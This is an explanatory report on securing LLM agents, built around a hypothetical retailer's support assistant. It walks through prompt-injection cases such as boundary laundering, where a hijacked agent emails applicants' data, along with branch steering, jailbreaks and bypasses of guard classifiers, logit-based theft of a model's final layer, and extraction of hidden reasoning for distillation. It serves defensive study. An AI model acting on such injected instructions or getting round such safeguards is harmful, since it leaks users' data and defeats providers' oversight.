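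The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, and that agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. The model then added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which a tool returns untrusted data, as long as users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another.

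The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for the instruction and another for values from tools, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% average comes mostly from GPT-4.1, at 36.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 24.6%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so CaMeL had nothing to prevent. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5 may simply resist the attacks in this benchmark. They also ran CaMeL without security policies, so these results measure only how well it protects the plan.

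### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves open

A protected plan can still use wrong values. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill in a file, the plan is correct, but the account number comes from the file, and anyone who can edit the file can replace it with their own. A policy that accepts any account number in the bill lets the agent pay the attacker, while one that accepts only numbers from the user also blocks the genuine bill. The user can confirm the number, or the software can compare it with a list of known payees, but neither solution is fully automatic. The problem is common, since in 36 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used, the user names the action but leaves some of the details to outside content.

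False statements can also pass through. If the supplier's email gives the wrong recall date, the quarantined model may extract it accurately and the manager will act on it. The manager can see from the label that the date came from the supplier's email, and so whom to call, but not whether the date is right. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), which describes a more recent system, lists among its open questions how to check the meaning of free text and how to catch harmful effects hidden behind a valid request.

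An attacker can also steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, one meant for a different situation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where a fake button can make the agent take a dangerous branch. In the retailer's case, the agent might follow a plan to issue a refund if a photograph shows damage and otherwise ask for more evidence. A doctored photograph would lead to the refund without adding a step to the plan. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring a separate check before high-risk branches.

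Some requests contain too little information for the privileged model to plan the work. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The actions depend entirely on a page that the privileged model must not read, so it cannot write the program in advance. Letting it read the page would make the task possible but remove the protection. Such requests accounted for 4 of the 57 tasks in AgentDojo but 12 of the 60 in AgentDyn.

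The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that several features of Python, including its error handling, make it hard to prove how information flows through a program. It suggests a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions. Plans in such a language would be easier to verify, but models might write worse ones because they have probably seen far more Python.

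Finally, CaMeL's design assumes that the user is trustworthy. It would protect a customer against a malicious document, but not the retailer against a customer who asks for a refund she is not owed. Incoming email is even harder to handle, because the customer's request is itself the untrusted text. If the privileged model read the email to make a plan, an attacker who wrote the email would control the plan.

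### New email and refund tools for the support assistant

The retailer can avoid this problem because its emails nearly always need one of a few responses. A programmer can write the plan once, so the retailer needs no privileged model for email and can keep the rest of CaMeL's structure:

1. The mail server checks that the sender's address is genuine, and ordinary code matches it to a customer account.
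2. A model without tools reads the email and returns an order number and one label from a fixed list, such as "damaged goods", "late delivery" or "other".
3. Code checks that the label is on the list and that the order belongs to the sender.
4. Code looks up the order and either fills in a standard reply or creates a refund request for staff. It sends anything labelled "other" to a person.

The chat assistant can keep its conversational replies, since the customer has logged in and sees only her own data. Both assistants need new tools:

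| Old tool | New tool | What ordinary code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Look up any order | Show this customer's orders | The customer's identity comes from the login or the verified sender |
| Send any text to any address | Reply to this customer | The recipient is the address on the account, with no copies or attachments, and links go only to the retailer's site |
| Refund up to 200 dollars | Request a refund for one item | The price comes from the order, the money returns to the original payment method, and each item can receive only one refund |

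For requests made in chat, code could automatically pay refunds of up to 50 dollars, limited to one per customer each month. Larger requests and all email requests would wait for staff. The daily ceiling of 1,000 dollars would apply to the automatic refunds. Once these refunds reached the ceiling, later requests should go to staff instead of being refused. Otherwise, an attacker could use up the limit to stop honest customers from getting their money.

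The email attack at the top of the threat list now fails in two places, because the code will not fetch another customer's order or write to another address. A malicious email that takes over the model reading it can still make the model return a wrong label or order number. The worst likely result is a false refund claim in the staff queue, which the sender could have produced by lying in an ordinary email. A planted document could still make the chat assistant give a customer false advice or request a refund she did not want. The refund would go to her own card, so whoever planted the document would not gain from it.

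The redesign relies on standard replies, which are less helpful than ones written for the occasion. Staff must also answer the emails labelled "other" themselves, which means 90 a day if 15% of 600 daily emails get that label. The retailer can add labels and replies for the most common of these, provided that each new action gets its own checks in code. A dishonest customer who claims that a 35-dollar kettle arrived broken may still receive 35 dollars, as she might have from a human agent.

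## Training models and adding filters to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection

The new tools limit what a hijacked assistant can do, but they do not make hijacking less likely. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training the model to resist them or by adding filters that block suspicious inputs and outputs.

### Training a model to rank or ignore instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's input by priority. Zhou and colleagues put the application developer's system prompt first, the user's message second, and third-party content such as documents and tool results last. The model's developer teaches it this order by training it on conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked source. Suppose the retailer's system prompt allows refunds only for damaged goods,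 and a customer writes that this rule no longer applies. The trained model should keep to the rule but still follow her other requests unless the system prompt forbids them.

StruQ and SecAlign are stricter, because they train the model to ignore all instructions in the data section of its input. The application puts the task in one section and the data in another, separated by reserved markers. In training, the developer hides commands in the data section. StruQ trains the model to answer as if those commands were not there. SecAlign trains it on pairs of answers, to prefer the one that does the real task over the one that obeys the hidden command.

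The stricter training would suit the retailer's redesigned email assistant, whose model never needs to follow instructions in an email. The chat assistant has to act on customers' requests, so its model needs to learn to rank instructions instead. Both kinds of training make the intended behavior more likely but don't guarantee it.

### Marking untrusted text and filtering it

Spotlighting changes only the prompt. The application marks emails and documents, for example with special delimiters, and the system prompt tells the model to treat the marked text as content, not as instructions. Microsoft uses spotlighting to isolate untrusted inputs, alongside a filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead describes spotlighting as marking the trusted text. It also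 describes prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

A guard classifier screens text without changing the main model or its prompt. An input classifier scores text before the main model processes it, and an output classifier scores the reply. If a score is above a threshold, the software blocks the text or sends it for review.

| Method | Who can deploy it | What the retailer can do |
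|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | The model's developer | Choose a model that has it, and put each text in the correct role |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Anyone who can train the model and set its input format | Little with a hosted model; more with an open-weight one |
| Spotlighting | The application developer | Add it to the prompt |
| Guard classifier on text | The provider or the application developer | Buy one, or train one on its own examples |
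| Probe on the model's activations | Whoever runs the model | Ask whether the provider uses one |

### How Anthropic built and tested its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of its guard classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks in the domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain.

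The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. The researchers turned this list into training data in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
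3. A language model generated new attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

They then fine-tuned two language models on the data as classifiers. The input classifier evaluates the whole prompt. The output classifier predicts after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, so the software can stop a reply partway through.

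To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 took part actively. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if, on a checklist of technical details, it scored at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none contained qualifying answers to all ten questions.

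One reported attack seemed to succeed at first because an error in the surrounding software let it send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Any company that adds an output classifier should check for the same error.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The bounty hunters attacked only the prototype, so their hours of failed attempts are weak evidence of how well the later version resists jailbreaks.

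Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a harder test, a public trial in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants received feedback from an automated grader on whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have.

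### The 2026 successor and later breaks

Because the first design checked prompts and replies separately, attackers could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt.

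Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. A probe first scores the main model's activations, which the model has already computed, so the extra cost is close to zero. In training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alarm. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the software combines the two raw scores, z:

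z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged and refused 0.05% of all traffic. According to Anthropic, the added compute is about 1%.

Anthropic also says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the first system's, 0.05% compared with 0.38%, but the two figures come from different tests. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the new system with their own version of the older design, refusals on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. The reduction in computation was much larger, at over 96%.

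The new design is probably more secure than the older one, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to measure by how much. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack got answers to all eight. The older design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find about four in 198,000 attempts on average, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

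In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures.

In another bypass, in June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the breach was minor because weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

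The retailer would need its own list of permitted and forbidden content, because none of these classifiers was built to protect a shop and a request for an undeserved refund contains nothing about weapons or hacking. The list could permit "the customer says an item arrived broken" and forbid "the text gives instructions to the assistant". The retailer could then generate examples of each in the same way.

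### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or automated methods not designed for the specific defence.

The researchers used four types of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement-learning attacks train another model to write better attacks. Search-based attacks repeatedly alter the most successful texts. The fourth was human red-teaming, in a competition with over 500 participants.

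| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
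| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

RPO adds an automatically optimised safety prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains a model against jailbreaks. MetaSecAlign is a later member of the SecAlign family. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while reading the input, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times.

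Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign's creators had reported a 2% success rate against their defense. In a subset of scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

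These results cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, access to the detector's confidence score. A stranger emailing the retailer would not have that score and would usually lack the patience for such an attack. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it was not designed to measure how much effort that takes.

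### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders can reply that a breakable filter still has value if it stops unskilled attackers and makes skilled ones work harder. Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful but limited. The attack by UK AISI suggests that breaking a filter can take skill, since a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak techniques to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

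Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how well these defenses work against indirect prompt injection. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The defenses were therefore much less effective against an attacker who could try repeatedly.

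Newer models do considerably better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of model therefore makes up to a tenfold difference on this benchmark, more than the retailer could expect from rewording its prompt, although the figures come from Opus 5's own vendor.

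At a 0.2% success rate, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 similar businesses would still hijack about 20 of their assistants. Results limited to 15 attempts also don't show how often attacks succeed within 1,000, and anyone can send the retailer 1,000 emails. Superalign, a secondary source, cites the system card for the older Opus 4.6. When that model operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

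Prompt injection attacks also failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A true success rate of up to about 2% could still produce no successes in that many scenarios. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A filter that makes successful attacks rarer is worth having when each success does little harm. A retailer, for example, can tolerate an occasional offensive reply or false refund claim. But even one leak of customer records in 500 attempts is too many when attempts are free, so protection against leaks has to come from limits on the model's tools.

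### How much a second filter adds

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% of attacks get past both, but this is correct only if the filters' errors are independent. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. If the filters' errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those, so 1% of all attacks get through. If the second misses half of the 100, 5% get through. In the worst case, it misses all 100 and provides no extra protection.

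Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of layers of this kind. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier therefore missed a quarter of the attacks that succeeded against the model and input classifier. It was still worth adding, but someone who assumed it would miss only 10% would have predicted a success rate of 0.2%.

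Filters that work in similar ways are more likely to make the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two external classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and an external classifier. They also found that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. The retailer cannot install a probe on a hosted model, but it can pair a classifier with ordinary code, such as a check that an order belongs to the sender. That check does not depend on wording, so phrasing that fools the classifier does not help an attacker pass it.

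Multiplying the filters' miss rates is even less reliable against an adaptive attacker, who can keep rewriting a text until it passes every filter. Nasr and colleagues bypassed combined guardrails as well as single ones. Adding filters can also block more legitimate messages. If two filters each block a different 1% of legitimate messages, together they block 2%.

### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest messages. The right setting depends on H, the harm of a missed attack, and C, the cost of a wrongful block. If p is the probability that a message is an attack, letting it through costs p × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C. Blocking is cheaper when

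p > C / (C + H)

For the retailer, wrongly holding an email costs about 2 dollars of staff time. With the original tools, a missed attack could leak customer records, costing perhaps 20,000 dollars. The threshold would be 2 / 20,002, or about 0.01%, and staff would read nearly every email. With the new tools, a missed attack would probably lead to a false claim for a 35-dollar kettle. If staff approve half of such claims, the average harm is about 18 dollars, and the threshold rises to 2 / 20, or 10%.

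A classifier's score is often not a true probability, particularly if its training data contained far more attacks than real mail does. It is safer to try several settings on past emails and compare the costs. Suppose the retailer receives 600 emails a day, three of them attacks:

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 10%, or 0.3 a day | 30%, or 0.9 a day |
| Honest emails held | 2%, or about 12 a day | 0.2%, or about 1 a day |
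| Daily cost if a miss costs 18 dollars | 29 dollars | 19 dollars |
| Daily cost if a miss costs 20,000 dollars | 6,024 dollars | 18,002 dollars |

The strict setting is cheaper when a missed attack costs more than about 36 dollars. Limiting the tools reduces the cost of a missed attack, so it also lets the retailer use a filter that bothers fewer customers.

Sharma and colleagues instead fixed limits on false alarms, such as an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. This avoids putting a number on the harm from a weapons disaster, but choosing the limits still involves an implicit judgement about that harm.

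Anthropic based its blocking decisions for Fable 5 on possible harm, so it blocked many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer when a block is wrong. The model's biology classifier was very broad at first, and Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution, its written rules, to permit more harmless uses. Raising the blocking threshold would have let through more requests of every kind, including harmful ones, whereas rewriting the rules targets the specific mistakes.

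A classifier can also have more than two outcomes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those to allow, monitor or block. Monitoring is useful when a message is suspicious but blocking it would annoy a customer who is probably honest.

### A configuration for the support assistant

The retailer should first choose a model with a low injection rate over many attempts, not just one, and put emails and documents in the role the provider reserves for outside content. Spotlighting costs only a few tokens, so it is worth adding even though skilled attackers can defeat it. The guard classifiers then need different settings in different places:

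| Where | What the classifier looks for | Threshold | What happens to flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming emails | Orders addressed to the assistant | Loose | Staff answer the email |
| New documents | Orders addressed to the assistant | Strict | The document stays in quarantine until someone reads it |
| Chat messages | Jailbreaks and attempts to override the rules | Loose | The software logs the message and blocks only the clearest cases |
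| Chat replies, read with the customer's message | Offensive text, and promises that break the refund policy | Moderate | The customer gets a standard reply and the offer of a human agent |

Documents get the strict setting because a bad one can affect every customer who asks about its subject, while holding a harmless one wastes a few minutes. The classifier will still miss a page that states a false returns deadline in plain language, so the policy index still needs its approval rules.

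The chat software should hold back each sentence until the output classifier has scored it, because it cannot withdraw words the customer has already read. It should give the same reply whatever the reason for a block, and never show a score. Withholding these details slows attackers down, though UK AISI's attack relied only on whether each input was blocked.

The retailer should measure both kinds of error again whenever the provider changes the model or the supplier updates the classifier, and include adaptive attacks in the test. It should also check that staff can keep up with the flagged messages. If they cannot, it should correct the rules that cause the most false alarms before raising the threshold.

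## Making models and system prompts harder to copy through the interface

Guard classifiers check for messages that break a rule. A competitor trying to copy the support assistant may never send one, because ordinary questions about kettles and returns produce the answers it wants to collect. Controls against copying therefore have to limit what the interface reveals and how much any one party can collect.

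The right controls depend on what the attacker wants. Recovering a model's exact parameters requires numerical scores, which a provider can withhold. Copying its behaviour requires only a large number of answers, which are harder to withhold because the provider sells them. An attacker may be able to obtain the system prompt in a single conversation.

### How output scores reveal a model's final layer

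Before an LLM picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Most of the model's layers work on turning the prompt p into a hidden vector h(p), which is a list of d numbers. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns:

z(p) = W · h(p)

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden dimension, d. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while d is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to recover part of several commercial models.

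Suppose an attacker collects the score vectors for n different prompts and places them side by side in a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then

Q = W · H, so rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank is the number of independent vectors, meaning vectors that aren't weighted sums of the others. Once n exceeds d, the rank almost always equals d. If d were 2, every score vector after the second would be a weighted sum of the first two, even with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An attacker who noticed this would know that d was 2.

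Rounding errors make real score vectors look slightly more independent than they are. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On five of six open models, this gave d to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757.

The same calculation recovers the final layer, but only up to a linear transformation. It produces a matrix W · G, where G is an unknown, invertible d × d matrix. The scores cannot reveal G because it cancels out:

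(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h(p)) = W · h(p)

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned full score vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for up to five tokens and also offered a logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two features over many queries, Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full vectors. They tested five models with OpenAI's permission:

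| Model | d | Cost of finding d (dollars) | Cost of the final layer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five values of d. The attack costs little, but it recovers only a small share of the model. In LLaMA 65B, the final layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

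OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. A provider can refuse requests that use both log-probabilities and logit bias, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Removing logit bias stops these particular attacks, but developers use it to keep a model's output to permitted words. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that use. Withholding log-probabilities also hurts developers who use a hosted model as a classifier, because they lose a score for setting its threshold.

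Only the provider can make these changes. The five models are now obsolete, and the campaigns that providers reported in 2026 collected answers and reasoning instead of parameters.

### Copying a model's behaviour from its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The developer does not need the teacher's parameters, and the two models can have different architectures. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Some distil other companies' models: Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Providers object to distillation without permission, particularly when it involves fraudulent accounts.

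In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies, including those three. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

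Other organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July and tried to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies said six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

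Readers have to take much of these public accounts on trust. Anthropic counted the exchanges in its own logs, and outsiders cannot check the counts without access to them. It also made the attributions itself, though it says that industry partners corroborated some of those in the February report. Anthropic uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how serious the problem looks.

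### Why a limit on each account can miss a campaign

Dividing Anthropic's exchange counts by its account counts shows how little each account may need to do:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 a day |
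| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

Even Alibaba's average is ordinary for a business customer. If the support assistant handled 600 emails a day with one model call each, and 100 chats with three calls each, it would make 900 calls a day. A daily cap low enough to stop Alibaba's average account would also stop the retailer. No practical cap would affect an account that makes six requests a day. The averages may hide a few very busy accounts that a cap would catch, but the operator could spread their traffic over new ones.

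Providers therefore look for signs that accounts are linked. In the February campaigns, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

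If a provider links 3,500 accounts, it can apply one limit to all of them and see their combined 3 million daily requests instead of 860 from each account. But the link can be wrong. Commercial proxy services resell access to many customers at once, and one network mixed distillation with unrelated requests across more than 20,000 accounts. Accounts that share an internet address may have nothing else in common, so a provider should require several signals before it bans anyone.

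Banning the accounts a provider has found may not end a copying campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require users it suspects to verify their identity. This makes new accounts more expensive, but honest users who come under suspicion also have to hand over identity documents and may wait for access.

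Identity checks do little against stolen API keys, because the keys belong to real companies that have passed the checks. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use stolen keys. The retailer could end up paying for someone else's distillation campaign and lose access when the provider blocks its key. It should keep the key on its server, set a spending limit and replace the key at the first sign of unexplained use.

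### How much capability a copy gains

Distillation can clearly transfer skills, but the size of the gain is much less certain. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic does not provide the measurements others would need to judge how large these gains are.

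The strongest public example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, and that Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from American models to develop it. The assessment does not measure how much worse the model would have been without distillation, since Zhipu also had its own researchers, data and computing power.

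In July, Sokhansanj (2026) made the sceptical case in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, pointing out that Anthropic's February report attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers. Anthropic's September report weakens this argument because it attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. But data collected in July cannot explain the quality of models that DeepSeek had already released. A fair test would train two copies of the same starting model, one with the harvested answers and one without, and compare them.

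### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this text can contain information that the final answer omits, which makes it especially valuable for training another model. Providers therefore hide or summarise it. The campaigns responded by trying to make the models reveal it. One company that Anthropic observed sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.

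Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers as an encrypted block, which they send back with the next request so Claude can continue from it. Attackers found that altering the earlier conversation could make Claude print the hidden text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a control that makes the API return an error unless the block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. On some models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account.

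The control also affects honest developers. Some shorten old messages to save tokens or change an agent's tools partway through a task, and both edits now cause errors unless the developers adapt their software. They can have the API discard the reasoning instead, but Claude may then need many more output tokens. Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and applies it to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

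In OpenAI's internal test with adaptive attacks, the average success rate for extracting reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

Anthropic's estimate concerns reasoning tokens on its own platform, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes, and no independent auditor has confirmed it. A provider can count only the extraction it detects, so an apparent decline could also mean that a campaign became harder to detect. Distillers can also move to another provider. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable's cyber capabilities and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards Zhipu judged weaker.

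The new methods include a two-stage classifier that detects extraction attempts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% for the classifier's false alarms. If that rate applies to each request, a business that sends 900 requests a day could have almost one wrongly blocked each day. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but customers may also have to pay for harmless requests that are blocked.

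Even with these controls, a patient distiller can collect the final answers and train on them, because a provider has to show them to paying customers. Hiding the reasoning makes each exchange less useful to a distiller, and limits and account linking reduce the number of exchanges it can collect.

### Watermarks and fingerprints as evidence

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. Suppose a secret key marks half of the possible tokens as preferred at each step, and the model chooses preferred tokens slightly more often. Another model trained on enough of this text may also favor those tokens. In 10,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 5,000 should be preferred, with a standard deviation of 50. If a suspect model produced 5,200, the excess would be four standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about once in 30,000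 tests.

This calculation treats the tokens as independent, which is only approximately true of real text. A distiller can also weaken the pattern by paraphrasing the answers or mixing them with other data. Watermarking requires control over how the model selects tokens, so the retailer cannot add a watermark to a hosted model. If the provider makes the preference too strong, honest users get worse text.

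A fingerprint is a set of unusual responses that identify a particular model or application. The retailer could put a few distinctive but accurate phrases about rare kettle faults in the assistant's instructions. If a competitor's assistant used the same phrases, the retailer would have grounds to investigate. The retailer should first check that the provider's base model does not produce the phrases without those instructions, because the competitor may use the same provider.

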